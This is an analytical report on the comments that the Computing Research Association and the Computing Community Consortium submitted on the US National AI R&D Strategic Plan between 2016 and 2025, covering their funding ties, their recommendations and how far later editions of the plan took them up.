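# Comments by the Computing Research Association and the Computing Community Consortium on the US National AI R&D Strategic Plan

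## How the plan is written and where public comments enter

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan is the US government's statement of which kinds of artificial intelligence research and development (R&D) federal agencies should support. The White House published the first edition in October 2016, updated it in June 2019 and May 2023, and invited comments on a rewrite in April 2025. Officials gather outside views through a request for information (RFI), a public notice inviting written comments before an agency makes a decision. The Computing Research Association (CRA) and its committee, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), have between them responded in every round. The CRA's members are mostly North American computing departments and laboratories, and the CCC develops and promotes long-range research agendas.

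### The plan and its legal footing

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads work on the plan. It acts through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across agencies, and through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. A NITRD task force on AI drafted the 2016 plan, according to *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (Wright, Hager and Mynatt, 2016). In May 2018 the White House chartered a Select Committee on AI under the council, and that committee took over updating the plan.

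The plan consists mainly of numbered priorities, called strategies. The 2016 edition had seven, and each later edition has added one. The year in brackets shows which edition introduced the strategy.

1. Make long-term investments in AI research (2016).
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together (2016).
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI (2016).
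4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure (2016).
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI (2016).
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks (2016).
7. Better understand what R&D workforce the country needs (2016).
8. Expand partnerships between the public and private sectors (2019).
9. Take a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research (2023).

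No update has dropped a strategy, so a commenter who wants something new can ask for a new strategy, which updates have added twice, or for a passage under an existing one. The existing headings are broad enough to cover almost any topic.

The plan guides agencies' spending on AI research but does not provide the money. When the second edition came out, Wright (2019) explained in *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* that agencies use it to guide their AI research within their own missions. Congress appropriates the money, and each agency then decides what to fund. The White House also directs agencies more explicitly through memos. In September 2025 the directors of OSTP and of the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the President's budget, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2027. AI and quantum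 computing came first, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). An official preparing a budget request probably has more reason to consult that memo than a strategic plan from two years earlier.

No statute called for the first two editions. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 then directed an interagency committee to write a strategic plan for AI, with goals, priorities and metrics for the agencies' work, and to update it at least every three years. Congress probably set a fixed interval because many agencies fund AI research and the field changes fast, so a list of common priorities goes stale. On that schedule, a successor to the edition of May 23, 2023 was due by May 2026. The officials who wrote the 2025 notice did not mention the act. They cited the founding law of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal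 funder of academic computing research, and Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025 and which calls for an AI Action Plan. They said the new R&D plan would align with that Action Plan.

### CRA and CCC

The Computing Research Association (CRA) is a non-profit association of institutions, which individual researchers cannot join. By its own count, it has nearly 300 members. Six are professional societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to the University of Illinois. The association's *CRA Members List* also includes IBM Research, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency. The membership therefore includes many likely recipients of federal research money and at least one part of the government that spends it.

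CRA's members pay annual dues, but grants bring in more. In fiscal year 2020, CRA had revenue of about $5.65 million, of which $3.50 million, or 62%, came from grants, including NSF's, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2022). The audit examined 11 NSF awards on which CRA had claimed about $24 million. By the year to June 2024, CRA's revenue had grown to $19.3 million, with 94% reported as contributions, according to tax filings cited in ProPublica's *The Computing Research Association Inc*. Contributions on the tax return include both government grants and gifts, so the 94% figure doesn't show how much came from the federal government or from private donors.

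NSF and CRA set up CCC in 2006 through a cooperative agreement, which involves the funding agency more closely than an ordinary grant does. CCC's council has a chair, a vice chair and 20 other members who serve staggered three-year terms, and both CRA and NSF oversee their selection. CRA looks after the health of computing research in general, while CCC works out what the field should study next, mostly through workshops and reports. According to CCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the agencies make the funding decisions, and CCC tries to make the best research ideas "potential winners" in those decisions.

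CRA handles requests to Congress for money. It joined five other computing organizations in a statement urging Congress to protect research budgets, as Hazenbush reported in *Leading Computing Organizations Urge Congress to Protect U.S. Research Investments*. CCC has less freedom. The National Science Foundation's *General Programmatic Terms and Conditions for NSF 10-573 Cooperative Agreement(s)*, which governed an earlier CCC award, barred it from spending the award on lobbying, including attempts to sway executive branch officials on any basis other than the merits. A signed comment that argues for a line of research on its merits seems to be allowed under that rule.

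The CCC council works with CRA's government affairs staff to submit one consolidated response to a federal request, according to Mackoul (2026) in *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*. The AI plan is one of many topics they comment on. The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Responds to the Community* lists ten responses for 2023 alone, on topics ranging from open-source software security to consent forms for digital health studies.

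Until recently, CCC's funding looked short-lived. In January 2024 NSF awarded it $5 million for two years (Griffin and Hazenbush, 2024, *CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community*). The award record on HigherGov, a database of federal awards, shows $5.2 million obligated and an end date of December 2027. In August 2026 CCC announced that NSF had renewed its support for four more years, to 2030, but did not give the amount. In late 2025 CCC's chair-designate was Bill Gropp, director of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), with a term running to June 2028. He could not formally start until NSF approved, according to NCSA's *Bill Gropp Named Chair of CRA’s Computing Community Consortium* (2025).

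NSF funds CCC and has a say in who runs it. It is also one of the agencies that the plan guides, and it submitted the 2018 and 2025 requests for comments to the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. This doesn't make CCC's comments insincere, but CCC talks to federal research officials regularly, so any of its ideas that appear in a later plan may have got there by some route other than a formal response.

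### One round, step by step

A round of public comment starts with a notice in the Federal Register. OSTP issued the 2016 and 2022 notices, and NITRD's National Coordination Office issued those in 2018 and 2025. The information the government requested changed considerably from one notice to the next.

In the first notice, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited views on eleven topics in AI at large, including its legal implications, its safety, its economic effects and the use of prizes to speed up applications. About five of the eleven bore directly on research: fundamental questions, gaps in current work, scientific training, multidisciplinary projects and training data. OSTP mentioned no draft plan, only a possible "public report" that might draw on its workshops and a new interagency subcommittee. If the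 2016 comments reached the plan's drafters, they therefore did so as general advice on AI, and nothing in the notice committed the drafters to use them.

From 2018, the government sought public comments on the plan itself. In its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), the National Science Foundation asked whether to revise the plan and, if so, which strategic aims to add, remove or modify. By 2022 the government had decided to update the plan, and it asked how to improve the text in NITRD's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022).

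The government's request for comments changed again in 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sought ideas for rewriting "the previous administration's" plan so that the United States stays dominant in AI. It asked what research would be needed over the next three to five years, especially in areas that industry is unlikely to fund because the commercial return is distant or doubtful. Its examples included the mathematical foundations of AI, hardware and architectures beyond deep learning, and AI for scientific discovery. This focus suits an association of academic departments, since much of its members' work has no early commercial return.

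Anyone may respond, at their own expense. Respondents had 25 days from publication in 2016. In 2018 and 2025 they had 30 days, and each person or institution could send only one response. A body with hundreds of member institutions can hardly consult them properly in a month, so it helps to have positions ready, and CCC can draw these from its workshop reports.

| Notice | Comments due | Length limit | Responses | Edition concerned |
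|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | July 22, 2016 | 2,000 words | 161 | 2016 plan, not mentioned in the notice |
| September 2018 | October 26, 2018 | 10 pages | – | 2019 plan |
| February 2022 | March 4, 2022 | – | – | 2023 plan |
| April 2025 | May 29, 2025 | 10 pages, ideally 2 | 333 posted | Rewrite of the 2023 plan |

*A dash marks a figure that the sources named in this section do not give.*

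The government publishes the comments after the deadline. OSTP released all 161 responses from 2016 for download, as its staff members Felten and Lyons (2016) announced. For 2025, NITRD posted 333 responses after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, though another NITRD page, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), has 332. Outsiders can use the published comments to judge the process by comparing them with the plan that followed.

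Officials draft the plan, and public comments are one of several sources they use. In 2018 the Select Committee was to weigh the comments in consultation with the council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI and an interagency NITRD working group. According to NITRD, the 2023 plan combined text from the two earlier editions with updates that drew on public responses and on the administration's and agencies' own evaluation of the 2019 plan. The officials concluded that the 2019 strategies were still broadly valid, so people who commented in 2022 were responding to a plan whose structure the government was inclined to keep.

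In 2025, officials said they would also consider the 10,068 responses to an earlier request about the AI Action Plan, about thirty times as many as the R&D plan received.

The drafters do not have to explain how they used the comments. The law requires agencies to answer significant comments when they make a binding regulation, but not when they issue a request for information. The 2025 rules also required every respondent to include a statement letting the government reuse the contents "without attribution", so the plan could include a sentence copied directly from a response without identifying its source.

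The last step is releasing the plan. The 2016 plan came out less than three months after comments closed, the 2019 plan after nearly eight months, and the 2023 plan after more than fourteen. The current rewrite has been slower still. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new R&D plan in July 2025. Thirteen months later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress on the action plan's 103 recommendations and classed 33 of them as not publicly verifiable. Its discussion of research covers shared computing, laboratories and testbeds, but does not mention a new R&D plan.

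## What CCC and CRA asked for in 2016 and 2018

In 2016, CCC responded with a write-up of a workshop it had just held with the White House. Much of the response concerned useful applications of AI. Its 2018 response instead made an argument about the kind of research intelligent systems need. CRA and three other societies endorsed that argument in a joint letter, and CCC promised the government a much longer document, the AI Roadmap, as further input.

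### The 2016 response

CCC's response is number 137 of 161 in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), OSTP's compilation of public responses. Ann Drobnis, CCC's director, submitted it. Many respondents addressed the topics in OSTP's notice by number, but CCC summarized its AI for Social Good workshop, with a section each on cities, the environment, health care and public welfare, followed by general observations and recommendations.

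CCC, OSTP and AAAI had hosted the workshop in Washington on June 7, six weeks before comments closed. One of the two keynote speakers, Lynn Overmann, was an OSTP adviser, according to Wright (2016) in *The Future of AI*. The other workshops in the series covered law and policy in Seattle, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York (Computing Community Consortium, 2016). Because safety had its own workshop, a summary of the Washington event was likely to lean towards benefits. Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017) defended that emphasis in the full workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*. They accepted that worries about ethics, safety and law were legitimate but did not want them to crowd out the good that AI was already doing.

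Terah Lyons, one of the report's eleven authors, was also the person at OSTP named in the notice to receive comments. She probably knew most of what CCC had to say before its written response reached her.

On cities, CCC concentrated on transport. Sensors show how people move, machine learning predicts how they will move next, and optimization methods are used to choose a response, such as when to change each traffic light. Hager and colleagues cited Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh that detects approaching vehicles and divides up the green time as they arrive. Most American signals follow a fixed schedule. In Surtrac's first deployment, travel times fell by 25% and waiting times by more than 40%, according to the research group that built it. The group's leader, Stephen Smith, co-wrote the report with Hager. CCC wanted more pilots like this, including larger ones covering pedestrians, bicycles,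 cars, vans and buses together. It also wanted research on how people change their habits when travel gets easier, since new trips could undo some of the gains.

The environmental section is more relevant to basic researchers. CCC described projects that already worked on a small scale, including PAWS, which uses game theory to plan game wardens' patrols so that they deter as many poachers as possible at the lowest cost. It said the methods fall short because most models cover a few species in one region and assume that climate, land use and animal behavior won't change. CCC asked for methods that work across a continent and for "risk-sensitive" methods, which choose a policy partly by how badly it could turn out and not only by its average result. It also wanted models that hold up against "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody thought to include. Safety researchers work on the same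 problem, although CCC raised it in connection with ecosystems.

In health care, CCC pointed to software that reads electronic records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, much earlier than standard care does. The obstacles it listed were mostly about data:

- Models trained on ordinary patient records can pick up bias. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, for example, so a careless model may conclude that the drugs do harm.
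- Researchers need ways to work with records that keep the data useful without revealing anything about individuals.
- Hospitals and others have little incentive to collect extra data or share what they have.
- Shared cloud platforms and common data formats would let more researchers into the field.

CCC said AI had not yet had much impact on public welfare. Its best example of work in this area was a system that the University of Chicago built with the city's health department to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could deal with the hazard before the children were harmed. CCC wrote that few AI researchers know how to work on such problems and few officials have worked directly with researchers, so it asked for funding to bring the two groups together.

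These are sensible requests, but CCC organized them by field of application, while the 2016 plan's strategies are mostly organized by type of research. To use the response, a drafter would have had to sort the requests by strategy, for instance moving the cloud platforms to the strategy on shared datasets and the work on unknown unknowns to long-term research or safety. The drafters could also draw on the workshop directly. According to CCC, OSTP's own report on AI that October built on the workshop series.

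### The 2018 response

The 2018 round was smaller, with 46 responses on NITRD's published list. CCC answered the questions about the plan with a general argument about AI research. CCC's summary of its response, the Computing Research Association's *CCC Response to NITRD RFI* (2018), is short and has no examples. The sepsis alarm from 2016 can serve as an example because each of CCC's points applies to it.

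CCC started from the view that learning methods will contribute to many applications but make up only part of a truly intelligent system. A program that has learned from past records can estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, but the doctor also needs to know why the alarm went off and which antibiotic to give a patient with an allergy and weak kidneys. To help with that, a computer needs medical knowledge in a form it can use and a way to reason and plan with it. This calls for research on representing knowledge, on reasoning and planning, and on combining all of these with learning. An agency that accepted CCC's view would avoid putting its whole AI budget into machine learning. Learned models now do much of the reasoning and planning that many researchers in 2018 expected to build separately, so the case for spreading the money looks weaker now, although developers still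 combine those models with databases, search tools and other software.

An intelligent system will also probably have many components. In the hospital, one program collects laboratory results, another estimates the risk, and a third decides when to alert a nurse. The system may fail even if each program passes its own tests, perhaps because the laboratory changed its reporting units and nobody updated the risk model. Researchers would need to work out how to predict a whole system's behavior from its parts and trace a bad result to the part that caused it.

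CCC then observed that AI systems often operate among people and other AI systems. For example, nurses who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, so an alarm that does well on old patient records may do little good on a ward. A second system that assigns beds may move patients in response to the alarm, which changes the data the alarm receives. This calls for research on how people and AI work together and how AI systems affect one another, and much of it has to take place where people use the systems.

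CCC also expected further progress in AI, especially with large amounts of data, to depend on faster and cheaper processing, communications and storage. A hospital that wants to monitor every patient continuously, for example, needs all three. This implies research on chips, networks and data storage, which many people would not count as AI. A broad definition of AI research suits CRA's member departments, which also employ specialists in those areas. CCC's technical point was also fair, as the growth of AI's demand for computing has since shown.

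CCC agreed with the government that AI needs sustained support for fundamental research, and it called for a concerted effort to set research priorities and make long-term investments. It named no programs or budgets in the summary. For specifics, it referred officials to the AI Roadmap, which it had just begun.

### The joint letter

On October 26, 2018, the last day for comments, CRA, AAAI, the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) sent a one-page letter endorsing CCC's response. The letter is in NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018). Together, the signatories claimed to represent more than 200 institutions and more than 100,000 computing professionals.

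The societies wrote that AI was far from a "solved problem". Citing CCC's comments, they said the country still needed the science behind "truly reliable, replicable, and scalable AI-based systems". Reliable systems keep working when conditions change, replicable systems produce results that other people can reproduce, and scalable systems still work with far more data or users. The societies concluded that federal support for fundamental research remained critical. They proposed no specific changes to the 2016 plan.

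The letter shows that the larger computing societies were willing to endorse one position, which is useful to an official who has 46 responses to read. It is weaker as independent support, because CCC is a committee of CRA, CRA's Peter Harsha was the contact for the letter, and Yolanda Gil, the president-elect of AAAI, co-led the AI Roadmap that the societies recommended. AAAI, ACM and SIAM also sent separate responses.

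The societies' best argument was the precedent of the Robotics Roadmap, which researchers had written about ten years earlier. The societies said it had "catalyzed" the National Robotics Initiative, a program in which several federal agencies funded robotics over many years. *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Wright, 2018) makes the slightly more modest claim that the Robotics Roadmap, one of CCC's first activities, "helped to launch" the initiative in 2011. Both accounts come from the side that wrote the roadmap, and neither explains how officials used it. Still, the example shows that in 2018 CCC hoped for a separate funding program for AI, beyond changes to the text of a plan.

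### The AI Roadmap

CCC announced the AI Roadmap on September 20, 2018, six days before the government asked for comments on the plan. Gil, of the University of Southern California, and Bart Selman, of Cornell University, led the roadmap and planned a series of workshops over the autumn and winter, with a report in spring 2019. Its stated aim was to inform federal priorities, including future spending on AI research. Wright reported that NSF's computing directorate supported the work and that Henry Kautz, one of its division directors, helped coordinate it. Federal officials could therefore follow the roadmap without relying on the formal comments.

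CCC had promised to bring in researchers from both universities and industry. Gil and Selman's draft of *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* listed 15 people as co-chairs, workshop chairs or steering committee members. Only one, Nina Mishra of Amazon, worked for a company. More people from industry may have attended the workshops, but academics were in charge.

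The finished roadmap has three research themes, and they follow on closely from the 2018 response.

- **Integrated intelligence** is about combining separate abilities, such as language, vision, reasoning and planning, in one system, and about giving systems broad stores of knowledge to draw on. It develops CCC's point about components.
- **Meaningful interaction** covers how AI systems communicate and collaborate with people, and how people can come to trust them for good reasons. It corresponds to CCC's point about surroundings.
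- **Self-aware learning** has nothing to do with consciousness. The goal is a system that can learn from few examples, explain what it has learned and recognize when it is out of its depth. A self-aware sepsis alarm would flag a patient unlike any in its training data and leave the judgment to a doctor.

The roadmap describes what the government should build in much more detail than the responses do. Gil and Selman proposed a national AI infrastructure with four parts: open platforms where researchers share data, software and computing; long-running challenges that the research community sets for itself; national research centers, each devoted to a long-term problem; and laboratories that apply AI to a public mission such as health. Academic researchers had less data and computing power than the largest companies, and the shared facilities were meant to narrow that gap.

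For the workforce, CCC and CRA recommended teaching AI at every level of education, programs to attract people to advanced degrees and keep them in research, and efforts to bring in underrepresented groups. They also wanted training for the engineers and technicians who build and maintain AI systems. They asked agencies to keep funding ordinary research grants, so that the new centers would not replace them.

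The final version came out in August 2019, two months after the 2019 plan, so the plan's drafters could have used only the draft or what agency staff heard at the workshops.

### Which priorities each document raises

The table compares the documents on basic research, trustworthy and safe AI, evaluation, and the workforce. Its entries for CCC's 2018 response are based on CCC's summary and what the four societies wrote about that response.

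| Document | Basic research | Trustworthy and safe AI | Evaluation | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC response, 2016 | Yes, mostly through applications | Yes: bias, privacy, unknown unknowns | Yes, as pilots in real settings | Yes: too few AI researchers who know public welfare |
| CCC response, 2018 | Yes, the main request | Not in the summary; the societies cite it on reliability | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
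| Joint letter, 2018 | Yes, the main request | Reliability only | No | No |
| AI Roadmap, 2019 | Yes | Yes, in two of the three themes | Partly, through community challenges | Yes, in detail |

The gaps in 2018 are a little surprising, because the 2016 plan had strategies for both evaluation and the workforce that CCC and the societies could have commented on. CRA's members train many of the country's AI researchers, yet the letter CRA signed contains no request about training them. The file that NITRD posted includes part of a 2013 letter to two senators defending a graduate fellowship, but that looks like a leftover from an old template.

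## What CCC and CRA asked for in 2022 and 2025

The administrations that asked for comments on the plan in 2022 and 2025 wanted to hear about very different things. CCC responded in 2022. CRA responded in 2025 with CCC's help, having already sent the White House six recommendations on AI policy that March. Both kept asking for long-term academic research, as CCC had in 2018. In May 2025 they added that AI would do little for science if the government neglected the other sciences.

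### 2022 and 2023

The officials who ran the 2022 round were interested in fairness as well as technology. Parker and Richardson (2022) wrote in *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology and Uses that Can Benefit Us*, which CCC reposted on its blog, that AI "too often compounds historical patterns of bias". Lynne Parker directed the White House office that coordinated federal AI work. According to the American Economic Association, officials also welcomed comments on international cooperation and on "inclusive pathways" into AI research. Written responses could run to ten pages. People could instead speak for three minutes at one of two online sessions, which were meant especially for groups "too often left out of the conversation" (NITRD, *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, 2022).

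The Computing Community Consortium lists a response to this notice on its website. The entry describes what the government wanted to know, but not who wrote the response or what they recommended, including anything they said about trustworthy AI, evaluation, shared computing or the workforce.

CCC was commenting on some of these topics elsewhere at the time. It lists ten responses for 2022. One, written with CRA-Industry, the CRA committee that works with companies, was about federal guidance on managing AI risks. Another was about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers shared access to computing power, data and tools. CCC had already commented on NAIRR in September 2021, with CRA-Industry and AAAI, in *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (Bradley, Bliss and colleagues, 2021). Its eight authors included Bart Selman, who had co-led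 the AI Roadmap, and Bill Gropp, who later helped write CRA's March 2025 response. CCC may have repeated these positions in its comments on the Strategic Plan, or left them out because it had stated them elsewhere.

In May 2023 OSTP asked for views on a broader national AI strategy. CCC's response promoted universities as the place for curiosity-driven, long-term research and stressed the importance of higher education, according to Hunter (2023), in *The CCC Responds to OSTP's Request for Information on National Priorities*. CCC announced the response on July 24, two months after the 2023 plan came out, so it cannot have shaped the plan. OSTP said it would also draw on the 2022 comments, including CCC's, for the new strategy.

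For each response, CCC recruits researchers and combines their opinions. Hunter (2023) wrote in *CCC's Recent Responses to the Community Highlights* that CCC had responded to five requests in "the past couple of months alone".

### How the question changed in April 2025

The April 2025 request was for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI, with a focus on research that companies neglect. In the Federal Register, officials supported that focus with two examples of AI methods that began in government-funded research: neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

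CRA had used the same two examples six weeks earlier, in its March response. One was the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for work on neural networks. The other was a recent Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on reinforcement learning. Officials may have taken the examples from CRA, but both prizes had been in the news, and anyone defending basic AI research might have chosen them.

The officials listed many possible priorities and left room for others. They did not mention bias, ethics or international cooperation, although the 2023 plan had a strategy on ethics and another on international collaboration. Commenters who wanted to keep those strategies had to raise the subjects themselves. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, treated such changes as normal in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying the plan had always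 reflected the priorities of the administration in office.

### CRA's six recommendations of March 2025

CRA had responded on March 14 to the earlier request about the AI Action Plan, and its recommendations also counted as input to the R&D plan. *CRA's Response to the Request for Information* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025) had 22 authors. Nineteen listed a university or academic institute as their affiliation, and three worked for CRA or CCC. None listed a company, although CRA-Industry helped prepare the response.

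They began with the "Tire Tracks" chart, a National Research Council diagram of how different parts of the US computing industry developed. It shows that university research went on for many years before products and markets appeared, and continued alongside research in companies. The chart is good evidence that the two kinds of research can complement each other, but weaker evidence for any particular level of funding, because it traces industries that succeeded and omits university research that never led to products.

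CRA's main request was for "precompetitive" research in universities, meaning work at too early a stage for companies to compete over. CRA argued that the government should back many different approaches because nobody can predict the next breakthrough. It said that companies tend to make incremental or product-driven advances, while academics look for ideas that could change the field in five or ten years. This contrast oversimplifies, since researchers mostly at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The argument for variety is stronger, because companies that compete to improve the same kind of model have little reason to fund alternatives.

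CRA wanted AI systems to go through a series of increasingly complex test environments before release. A hospital's sepsis alarm, for example, might be tested on old records, then on a simulated ward, and then on one real ward with doctors checking every alert. CRA wanted the tests to measure effects on individuals and the economy, and how systems perform under specific regulations. It did not say who would run the tests or whether developers would have to pass them. An R&D plan could fund the design of such tests, but making them compulsory would require a law or regulation. Tests before release also miss problems that only appear in everyday use. In a separate blog post, the Computing Community Consortium asked for evaluation "in deployed settings" as well.

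CRA also asked the government to fund two computing programs fully and "without delay". These were NAIRR, for researchers in every state, and Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), for scientific and national security problems that concern the Department of Energy. CRA compared them to the facilities the government has long provided for astronomy and physics. It said both had strong bipartisan support in Congress but did not say how much they would cost. This is CRA's most concrete request, and officials could easily check whether they had met it. However, rewriting the plan would not be enough to meet it, because Congress appropriates the money.

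CRA's recommendation on energy was more detailed. Citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it said that data centers' electricity demand had tripled in a decade and was expected to double or triple again by 2028, reaching between 6.7% and 12% of the US supply. CRA said new power plants and transmission lines would not solve the root problem, which is the energy that AI models need. It wanted several agencies to fund research on better use of data, more efficient algorithms and computing techniques, and entirely new ways to train and run models. Companies already have good reason to cut their electricity bills, so the case for public money is strongest for the entirely new methods. Cheaper computing may also lead people to use more of it, much as CCC warned in 2016 that easier travel could generate new trips.

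Under the heading of human-centered AI, CRA asked for research on what makes a system trustworthy, including its privacy, safety and security, and whether people can understand how it reaches its results. CRA thought this mattered most in fields such as health care and law. It also wanted national priorities, guidelines and "dynamic, adaptive, intelligent governance (not mere regulations)", but it did not explain what that governance would involve.

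The last recommendation was about the workforce. The 2018 joint letter had no request on that subject. CRA wanted federal money to retrain workers and to study how AI can help people do their jobs without replacing them. It also wanted NSF to arrange more research partnerships between universities and companies, and more research places for undergraduates, so that more Americans would go on to a PhD.

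All six recommendations have some counterpart in the examples that officials gave in April.

| CRA's recommendation, March 2025 | Closest example in the April 2025 notice |
|---|---|
| Precompetitive academic research | Algorithms and mathematical foundations with no immediate commercial use |
| Evaluation before release | Standards, security and reliability |
| NAIRR and FASST | Infrastructure for AI researchers; AI for scientific discovery |
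| Computing efficiency | New hardware and computing paradigms, with no mention of energy |
| Human-centered AI | Human-AI interaction |
| Education and workforce | AI and education that support American workers |

Because the match is so broad, a new plan that included all six topics would be weak evidence of CRA's influence. A plan that included more specific ideas, such as the series of test environments, would be better evidence.

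### The argument of May 2025

Two weeks before the May deadline, CCC encouraged computing researchers to send responses of their own, according to Gill (2025), in *Call for Input*. CRA then responded with CCC's assistance. In a summary on May 30, the Computing Community Consortium described AI as an "amplifier" of scientific inquiry that cannot replace it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up research by finding connections in large amounts of data, which leaves scientists more time for experiments.
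2. AI relies on other disciplines to produce the data, ask the important questions and check the answers.
3. In universities and national laboratories, those disciplines rely on federal agencies, including NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy and Defense.
4. If the government neglects those disciplines, AI will therefore also make slower progress.

CRA and CCC concluded that the government should invest in every scientific and engineering discipline as well as in AI. They explicitly included the social, behavioral and economic sciences.

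The first two steps have good support. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971, and would have had little to learn from without those decades of slow experiments. The second step is less secure for questions and checking than for data, because AI systems now generate more of the questions and do more of the checking themselves, particularly in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof. But a model cannot predict from old records alone how patients will react to a new drug, so people still have to run clinical trials.

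Some fields depend on federal money more than others. Drug companies pay for much medical research, but few companies would pay for a telescope. The officials who wrote the April notice had already accepted the general point.

The weakest step in CRA and CCC's argument is from the claim that AI needs other disciplines to the conclusion that all of them should be funded. AI may depend heavily on biology and hardly at all on some other field, and the argument gives no way to tell which. If AI only multiplies what other scientists produce, halving the other sciences also halves what AI can add to them. The same cut does less damage if AI can do some of the scientists' work. CRA and CCC assumed that AI only multiplies, so their case gets weaker as AI takes on more of a scientist's job.

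CRA and CCC could have made a more direct case for the social sciences. In March, CRA had asked for tests of how AI systems affect individuals and the economy, and for research on AI that helps workers. Computer scientists cannot do this work well without economists and psychologists. In its separate post, CCC urged AI researchers to become "pseudo-experts" in the fields they work with, naming the social sciences as one example.

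The plan covers AI research, and its drafters do not set the budgets for chemistry or economics. They could add a passage on AI for science or recommend joint projects with other disciplines, but the broader request was a matter for the White House and Congress. A request to fund everything would also give little help to an official with a fixed AI budget. ITIF's request to prioritize research that links a system's technical design to its performance was more useful to such an official.

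### The objection from self-interest

CRA asked for money that many of its members would receive, and it disclosed in its March response that NSF funds CCC. A reader might reasonably expect the two organizations to recommend more academic research regardless of the evidence.

The May response is weaker evidence for this objection than the March one, because in it CRA and CCC asked for money for every science, including fields that compete with computing for grants. This was partly self-interested, since a university's computing department suffers when the university as a whole loses money. The White House had also proposed deep cuts to NSF earlier that month, so defending all of science was a way of defending computing too. But if CRA and CCC had only wanted more for their own members, it would have been easier to ask for AI money alone.

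The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also endorsed federally funded research in its response, calling it "a vital part of the technology innovation cycle." Its members include some of the largest developers and users of AI. They can build on research that taxpayers paid for, but most of them do not depend on research grants, so their support makes it more believable that public research is useful to industry. It does not show how much the government should spend or whether the money should go to universities.

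CRA's self-interest matters most where it asked officials to take its word. Its claim that academic laboratories are "best positioned" to do foundational research is much harder to check than the electricity figures or the history of neural networks, and CRA did not compare these laboratories with national laboratories or independent institutes. It also did not say what the government should spend less on.

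### Changes in wording

The contents of the 2022 response have not been established, so the 2025 response is best compared with the government's own language in 2022 and with CCC's earlier documents. The 2019 AI Roadmap had called for bringing underrepresented groups into AI. In March 2025 CRA wrote instead about "rural Americans", whose needs might differ from those that current AI serves, and about "domestic" undergraduates. It cited an executive order from President Trump's first term to support its request for trustworthy AI. The response did not use the words "bias", "fairness" or "ethical".

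Six days later, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) summarized the same recommendations for an audience of computing researchers. CCC wrote that testing would help AI meet "ethical standards" and that research would make systems "ethically responsible". CRA seems to have chosen words that the new administration would accept while still asking for much of the research on trustworthy AI that its members wanted.

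## How far the plans reflect the comments

It is hard to trace any passage in the published plans to a formal response from CRA or CCC, because the plan already contained much of what they asked for and other commenters asked for most of the rest. CCC's workshops and reports influenced the plans more clearly, particularly the 2019 edition.

### A test of uptake

A request from CRA or CCC can have one of four outcomes:

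1. Already there: an earlier edition covered the subject before CRA or CCC raised it. Their support may still have helped to keep it in.
2. New and specific: a later edition adds it, in detail close to CRA's or CCC's, and few others had asked for it. This is the best evidence of influence.
3. New but widely requested: a later edition adds it, but so many people had asked that nobody can tell whose comment counted.
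4. Absent: no later edition includes it.

The first outcome is easy to spot in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which reprints the 2016 text almost unchanged and puts new material in shaded boxes above it. The Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) mixes old and new text, so a reader has to compare the editions passage by passage to find it.

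The table starts with the 2018 round. CCC's 2016 response had no earlier plan to compare with, and OSTP had already raised safety, data and training in its notice, so the presence of those topics in the first plan is weak evidence of CCC's influence. There is no later plan to compare with the 2025 requests.

| Topic | Request | Wording in the plans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Sustained long-term funding (2018) | "long-term investments in AI research" (2016) | Already there |
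| Basic research | Combine learning with reasoning (2018) | "comprehensive reasoning architectures" (2019) | New and partly specific |
| Basic research | Protect ordinary grants when funding new centers (AI Roadmap) | None in 2023 | Absent |
| Trustworthy and safe AI | Reliable systems (2018) | "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy" (2016) | Already there |
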